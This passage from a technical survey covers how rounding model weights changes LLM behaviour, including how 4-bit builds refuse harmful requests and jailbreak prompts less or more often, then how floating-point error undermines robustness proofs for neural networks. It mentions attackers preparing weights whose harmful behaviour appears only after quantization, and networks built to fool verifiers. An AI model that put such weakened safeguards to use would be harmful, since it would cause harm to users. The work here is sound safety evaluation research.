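Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips nearly balance, even though a model has more right answers to lose and a wrong answer can change to another wrong one, because models are less sure of their wrong answers. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

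Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and rounding its weights makes it lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers become correct, it gains about 26, so accuracy falls by only 0.4 points even though 56 answers flip between right and wrong. Perplexity can also hide changes, because higher probabilities on some tokens offset lower ones on others. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4.

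### Churn and shift in refusals

Kaya tested whether rounding changes refusal in three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. All versions of each model received the same prompts, and another language model judged whether each reply did what the harmful request asked. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

The tests used two settings. In the forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant reply, and either continued that reply or backed out. In the free start, the model wrote its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusal.

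Shift is the net change in the compliance rate, and churn is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. With the forced start, 104 of Llama's 562 labels changed at 4 bits, half toward compliance and half away from it, so churn was 18.5% and shift was zero.

Kaya used 8-bit builds as a control. They predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but at most 35% of their forced-start replies were identical to the original's, and the judge's label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Rerunning the original weights reproduced 100 out of 100 replies for both models Kaya checked, so the changes came from rounding the weights, which probably flipped near-ties between tokens. A changed label is therefore weak evidence that a build is less safe. The table shows the forced-start results, with shifts in percentage points.

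| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

Only Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly. Its 4-bit build continued the harmful reply more often than the original model did, with 68 labels changing toward harm and 33 away from it.

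Kaya also labeled 800 of the forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which build had written them. These labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure, with a 95% interval from +6.0 to +33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya read every pair of replies on which the judge's two labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm. Each of those 25 pairs stands for about 16 prompts, so one different label moves the estimate by nearly three points. The judge also missed harm that Kaya saw, often in replies cut off by the 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Both sets of labels show the shift in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

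In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B changed the most. The original complied with 45.0% of the held-out prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points. Compliance dropped by 1.3 points in the 8-bit build, which could easily be chance, and by 16.0 points in the MXFP4 build. Qwen2.5-3B shifted by −2.3 points and Qwen3-4B by +3.8, but neither shift was significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Qwen3-4B had shifted by +10.0 points on an earlier set of 200 prompts, so without the held-out set Kaya would probably have reported a third effect.

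The 4-bit Llama build refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it was not simply safer. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya had not planned this comparison, and it is based on 22 changed labels.

### The interval behind the 10.3-point drop

Of the 400 held-out prompts, 54 got a compliant answer only from the original Llama model and 13 only from its 4-bit build. For the other 333, the two models' answers had the same label. These counts are enough to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between the two models' compliance rates.

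Each prompt scores −1 if only the original complied, +1 if only the 4-bit build did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the shift, (13 − 54)/400 = −0.1025. The average squared score is the churn, 67/400 = 0.1675. The variance is the churn minus the square of the shift, 0.1675 − 0.0105 = 0.157, and the standard error is √(0.157/400) = 0.0198. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the shift runs from −14.1 to −6.4 points. Kaya's interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the prompts, runs from −14.0 to −6.2.

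McNemar's test uses the 54 and 13 to check whether there is any shift at all, and leaves out the prompts on which the builds agree. If rounding only added noise, each of the 67 changed labels would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur less than once in two million tries.

If each build had answered its own set of 400 prompts, the margin of error would have been 6.7 points instead of 3.9.

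### Errors of the same size with different effects

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might make Llama refuse more and Qwen2.5-3B refuse less. To test this, Kaya made BF16 models with errors as large as the real rounding errors but arranged differently. One build reversed the sign of every error. Three shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three used random errors from a bell curve, scaled to match. Two more builds used the real errors at half and twice their size. The table shows how refusals shifted in the two cases where the real 4-bit build had changed them.

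| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added to BF16 weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
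| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the shift, and a larger error gave a larger shift in the same direction. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Neither reversed build differs significantly from the original by itself, although both differ clearly from the real 4-bit build. Llama's three shuffled builds also shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift. This suggests that part of Llama's drop comes from something shuffling doesn't change, such as which groups have large errors. Six random draws per model are too few to settle this.

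The half-size error raised Llama's average loss on harmless replies, a standard check, by only 0.005, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, even though compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

### What a bound on the error leaves out

For a small error, the change in any smooth measure f of a model's behavior is approximately a sum over the weights,

f(W + E) − f(W) ≈ g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …

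where gᵢ measures how sensitive f is to weight i. Whether a model complies with one prompt is a jump, but the rate over hundreds of prompts can change gradually enough for the formula to be useful. It accounts for the pattern in Kaya's table. Reversing E reverses the sum, doubling E doubles it, and random errors with mean zero give zero on average.

If two weights have sensitivities 3 and −3, errors of 0.01 and −0.01 change f by 0.06, and the reversed errors change it by −0.06. Errors of 0.01 and 0.01 don't change it. Classical theory limits the size of the change to the size of the errors times the size of the sensitivities. All three pairs of errors are the same size, so the limit is 0.06 for each. The limit is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model will refuse more, refuse less or stay the same.

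The probabilistic bounds don't give the direction either, because they treat the errors as random. The effect on refusal may well average out across many random versions of E. But everyone who downloads a build gets the same E, and Kaya's individual random and shuffled builds moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points.

Direction also matters for security, because an attacker can prepare weights so that bad behavior appears only after rounding.

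### Builds that kept their quality scores and refused less

Kaya's largest shift was toward more refusal. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports far larger shifts toward less refusal. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to about 2.5, and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. In nine combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality score rose or stayed within two points of the original's. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds.

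Quality and safety also had no consistent relationship. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. A rule that approves a build on its quality score would therefore need a different form for each model, and finding that form would require testing safety directly.

The 12-to-68-point range comes from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which covers the same 51 rows, also gives results from a language model that judged each reply. The table compares the two measures for seven of the nine rows. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference text. All changes are in points.

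| Build | Quality score | Refusal, by phrases | Refusal, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S (GGUF, 3.5 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K (GGUF, 2.5 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.7 |

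By the judge's count, the two GGUF builds barely changed and would not meet Kadadekar's threshold of a 10-point drop. The five AWQ and GPTQ builds still lost 22 to 44 points, too much for chance or wording to explain.

### Why the audits disagree

Kaya and Kadadekar both tested AWQ and GPTQ on Llama 3.2 3B and got different results. Kadadekar found that both methods cut refusal by more than 20 points. In Kaya's free start, the AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original, which is within chance, and the GPTQ build complied 5.2 points less often. The two tests used different prompts and different conversions. Kadadekar used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ programs with groups of 128 weights, while Kaya used MLX's versions with groups of 64. If the specific rounding error decides the outcome, two AWQ builds of the same model can behave differently.

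Running the builds in different programs may also have contributed to Kadadekar's drops. Banterhearts ran the GGUF builds, including the 16-bit originals of the smaller models, in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Hugging Face Transformers. A difference in how the two programs format prompts could change refusals even without rounding. One reason to suspect this is that Llama 3.2 1B's quality score rose by more than eight points, and rounding to 4 bits is unlikely to improve a model. Banterhearts attributes the rise to longer replies to harmful prompts, but Kadadekar measured quality on separate tasks such as summarization and coding. Kaya avoided the problem by comparing each llama.cpp build with a BF16 version in the same program.

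Some 4-bit conversions fail. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B assigned the original model's replies about 11,000 times less probability per token than the original did, and Kaya excluded it. Banterhearts could not convert Phi-2 to AWQ. The GPTQ build of Phi-2 ran, but its replies to harmful prompts often began with an unrelated phrase and its text became less coherent, so it may have been partly broken. A developer would want to catch such a build, but its behavior is weak evidence about sound 4-bit conversions.

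Phrase matching adds a different kind of error because rounding can change the wording of refusals as well as their number, so a phrase matcher may count a reworded refusal as compliance. At Q4_K_M, Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell by ten points according to the phrase matcher, but the language-model judge put it at 100% both before and after rounding. Mistral 7B's refusal rate at Q4_K_M was 22% by phrase matching and 93% by the judge. Language-model judges also make mistakes, as Kaya's hand labels show. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Kadadekar's judge on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, but the two models could make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels.

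Q4_K_M is the format on which Kaya and Kadadekar agree, with both finding little change in refusal rates. In Kadadekar's six models, the refusal rate scored by the judge changed by at most 2.7 points. Kaya found no significant shift in either model tested (−1.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and +2.5 for Llama), although 15.8% and 11.5% of the labels changed, respectively. Q4_K_M's extra half bit per weight doesn't explain the stability, since an affine build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.0 bits per weight still shifted by +4.1 points. Kadadekar's models may also have had little room to change, because several already refused nearly all the harmful requests before rounding.

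Other researchers have found little change at 4 bits. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models with a panel of six judges. In seven of them, 4-bit AWQ lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the model with the weakest defenses, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with up to 9 billion parameters at BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The share of harmful replies changed by at most three percentage points.

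Averaging over models can hide shifts in opposite directions, like those Kaya found. Kaya's forced-start results are not significant when pooled across the three models, because only Qwen2.5-3B shifted. So 4-bit models can be about as safe as the originals on average even if one of them has become much less safe.

Model size probably matters, but the evidence is thin. Larger models flipped fewer answers in tests by Dutta and colleagues, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 still flipped 3% to 8% at 4 bits. Ferrara found that compressed models as large as Gemma 4 31B still refused harmful requests. In open-ended answers, the same models produced unprompted stereotypes 24% to 27% of the time across the compression levels. Because that share changed so little, it is clearer evidence of a gap in the usual tests than of an effect of rounding.

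Rounding attention's stored keys and values instead of the weights can also weaken refusal. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no number of bits that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

### Looking for a cheaper check

Testing refusal directly requires generating and judging hundreds of replies for every build, so a quicker warning sign would be useful. The obvious candidates, such as loss of likelihood, have not worked. In Kaya's tests, MXFP4 reduced likelihood the most in every model, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Likelihood also did not reveal that this build failed to stop in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts and went on to invent the user's next message. This fault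 remained when Kaya ran the rounded weights in BF16, so it came from the weights.

Measurements inside the model have done little better. Refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations along this direction, as expected for a model that refuses less, but MXFP4 and one of the random errors moved them nearly as far without changing behavior. Kadadekar found that the direction stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B's internal activations separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones less well at 4 bits, yet the share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

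Kadadekar's best screen measures changes in how a model words its refusals, such as how many different openings it uses. It flagged all nine dangerous rows and a tenth borderline one, and cleared 23 of the 45 rounded builds. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on the same 45 builds, so it may do worse on new ones. The screen also requires replies to harmful prompts, and collecting those is most of the work of a direct test.

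The number of prompts that test needs depends mainly on churn. When the shift is small, the margin of error for n prompts is about 1.96 × √(churn/n). With 17% churn, a margin of three percentage points takes about 730 prompts and a margin of one point takes about 6,500. Both the original and the build must answer every prompt.

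## Proofs about networks in real numbers and in floating-point numbers

A test covers only the inputs that someone chose, while a mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once. Researchers have developed such proofs for small networks, mostly ones that classify images. But a proof describes a mathematical function, and the guarantee can fail if that function leaves out the rounding that the actual program does.

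### What a robustness proof guarantees

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network classify an image differently. A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a particular image x. The distance can be the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its answer can't change if the margin, the top score minus the runner-up's, stays positive for every input within ε of x. A complete verifier can settle every case, given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster but fail to prove some guarantees that are true. One fast incomplete method uses a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at x is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the answer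 can't change.

Most verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers. Suppose a proof shows that the margin never falls below 10⁻⁷, and both scores are close to 1. FP32 numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so scores of 1.000000065 and 1.000000165 round to the same number, and the answer depends on how the program breaks ties. Computing the scores also introduces rounding errors. For a sum of 100 positive products, the estimated error √n·u is 6 × 10⁻⁷, six times the margin, so the program could well put the wrong class first even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

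### Proofs that failed on the running network

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) proves that margins this thin always exist. Suppose a network is robust at one input and gives a different answer at another. Along a path from the first input to the second, the smallest margin within distance ε of each point goes from positive to negative. In real numbers it changes continuously, so it passes through every tiny positive value.

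Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on two small networks, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one for small color photos (CIFAR-10). They changed the brightness of test images until the proof only just held, then searched for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They tried five ways of computing the convolution layers in PyTorch, two on ordinary processors and three on GPUs. Using 32 images from each dataset, they found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest GPU method, which has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

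Proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and promising it only for 0.09999 is not a reliable fix, according to Jia and Rinard, because nothing guarantees that rounding errors are smaller than the gap. Slack did help in one of their tests, where CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the borderline ones.

MIPVerify can also give wrong results when the network and the verifier use the same 64-bit format, because they may add numbers in a different order. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks that exploit this difference, and MIPVerify wrongly reported them robust with each of the three solvers tried. A very small change to the weights stopped this construction from working, but the researchers expect that others are possible. They argue that a verifier should examine the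 network as the computer executes it, including the order of addition. This would be hard to do for a language-model server, where the order can depend on other users' requests.

### Interval arithmetic and its cost

Interval arithmetic is the classical way to get a guarantee despite rounding. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them.

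BF16 cannot store 1.01, so the program would use the interval from 1.0078125 to 1.015625. Subtracting 1 gives the interval from 0.0078125 to 0.015625, which contains the right answer, 0.01. Ordinary BF16 arithmetic returns only the lower limit. The interval's upper limit is twice its lower one, which shows how uncertain the result is.

A verifier starts with intervals that cover every input within ε of the example and carries them through the network. If the final lower limit of the margin is positive, the answer can't change for any of those inputs. The values in a network that rounds to nearest in the same format and adds in the same order as the verifier also stay inside the intervals.

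The program has to compute two limits for every number, but the bigger problem is that the intervals become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Nearly all the values in a network depend on the same inputs, so this happens constantly, and the intervals widen from layer to layer, much as the multiplied bounds for GPT-2 did. *TAO (2025)*, a system for checking a network's results across devices, bounds the rounding error of each operation separately because carrying bounds through a deep network is impractical.

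The guarantee also holds only for the arithmetic that the verifier assumed. Jia and Rinard note that a faster convolution method or a switch to BF16 hardware would invalidate it, and they ask verifier developers to list their requirements for the running program.

### Verifiers that account for the network's rounding

Rounding can invalidate robustness certificates based on Lipschitz constants, even though these methods overestimate how much a network's output can change. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that does its own calculations in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. In all three FP32 networks tested, it approved inputs that had counterexamples, at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same networks ran in FP16, whose unit roundoff is 8,192 times as large, the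 distances were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

People usually certify these networks for distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At those distances, Murray's search found no counterexample for any certified test image, so the real-number certificates seem safe in practice for ordinary FP32 networks. But in an MNIST network that Murray had altered to enlarge its rounding errors, at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had counterexamples at the usual distance. The alteration lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier could not detect it because the original and altered networks behave almost identically in real numbers.

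No Lipschitz constant can cover rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. Murray therefore keeps the real-number constant and adds two error limits:

1. The computed margin at x is at most E₁ above the exact margin there.
2. The exact margin falls by at most Lε between x and any input within distance ε.
3. The computed margin at that other input is at most E₂ below its exact margin.

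The answer can't change if

computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂

With a margin of 2 and Lε = 1.5, the two errors together must stay below 0.5. Murray first checks that nothing can overflow, then derives E₁ and E₂ from the standard model, using a worst-case factor that holds for every order of addition. Before release, a developer can tighten both limits by running the network in FP64 and measuring how large its values are and how far the FP32 values differ from them.

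The table shows the share of test inputs that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. It compares Murray's method with DeepPoly, an older incomplete verifier that can add an allowance for the rounding of each product. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Murray, real numbers | Murray, FP32 | Murray, FP32 with measurements | DeepPoly, real numbers | DeepPoly, FP32 |
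|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The comparison favors DeepPoly because it had to cover a smaller region around each input and left out some of the FP32 rounding. It still lost most of its proofs on three of the five datasets, because its allowances for individual products compound through the layers.

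Murray's method lost the most on CIFAR-10 because the input vectors there are about 207 times as long as the change the proof covers, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, so it uses up more of a small allowance. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers and lost less than one percentage point.

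In FP16, neither method could prove anything. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, so nu is 1.5 and the certifier stops. Real chips usually keep totals in FP32, which would make the limits much smaller, but Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this. The theory also requires activation functions that don't round, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it doesn't cover the softmax in a language model.

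Another approach is to check the program's source code with general software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic exactly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of them, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

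In one of the examples, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real numbers but can decrease in FP32. It returns 0.9375 for 15 but about 0.93749994 for 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a result halfway between two FP32 numbers. The tie rounds up, which makes the divisor too large and the quotient too small.

### Networks that compute by rounding

Rounding can also remove errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse grids. If both are multiples of 1/8, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/64. If the program's result is off by less than 1/128, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/64 gives the exact answer. The chip then computes the same function that the proof describes.

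A coarse grid also lets a network compute exactly some functions that it could otherwise only approximate. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a small ReLU layer that tests whether a number is positive. It returns 0 for x ≤ 0, 1 for x ≥ ε, and x/ε in between, because a ReLU layer can't jump from 0 to 1 in real numbers. If the program first rounds x to a multiple of 1/8, 0.05 becomes 0 and no value falls between 0 and 1/8. With ε = 1/8, the layer then computes an exact step function of the rounded x.

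In exact arithmetic, a network whose activation function returns its input unchanged is a linear function, however many layers it has. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators (2025)* proves that a floating-point network of this kind can exactly match any target function whose values are rounded to the format, with rounding as the only source of nonlinearity. Such a network would stop working in exact arithmetic, so a proof about its real-number version would describe a different function. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers (2026)* likewise defines its layers directly on floating-point numbers.

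Other proofs use the low precision of real models but don't depend on rounding errors. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that a softmax transformer with rounded activations and attention weights can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm, by writing out the machine's steps as tokens. The model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

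Earlier constructions of this kind need more precision as the text gets longer, and rounding can break them at short lengths even in 32 bits. For example, a model that stored a token's position as one BF16 number could not represent position 257. Brösamle and Eckstein write the position in binary, with one vector entry per digit, so 17 entries cover 131,072 positions. All the values passed between layers are meant to be −1, 0 or 1, which every format stores exactly.

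Softmax and rounding still disturb these values. If the highest attention score is β above the next different score, using softmax instead of picking the highest score causes a total error of at most 2ne^(−β) for n tokens. For a million tokens and a lead of 20, that is about 0.004. An extra feedforward step after attention resets every value within 0.25 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, so errors don't build up from layer to layer. BF16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

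Ordinary trained models can't rely on this correction because their activations take many different values, and the correcting step would have to grow with the number of allowed values. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. A model with six layers did poorly on puzzles that took up to about 16,000 tokens. Switching its activations from BF16 to FP32 made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the poor performance.
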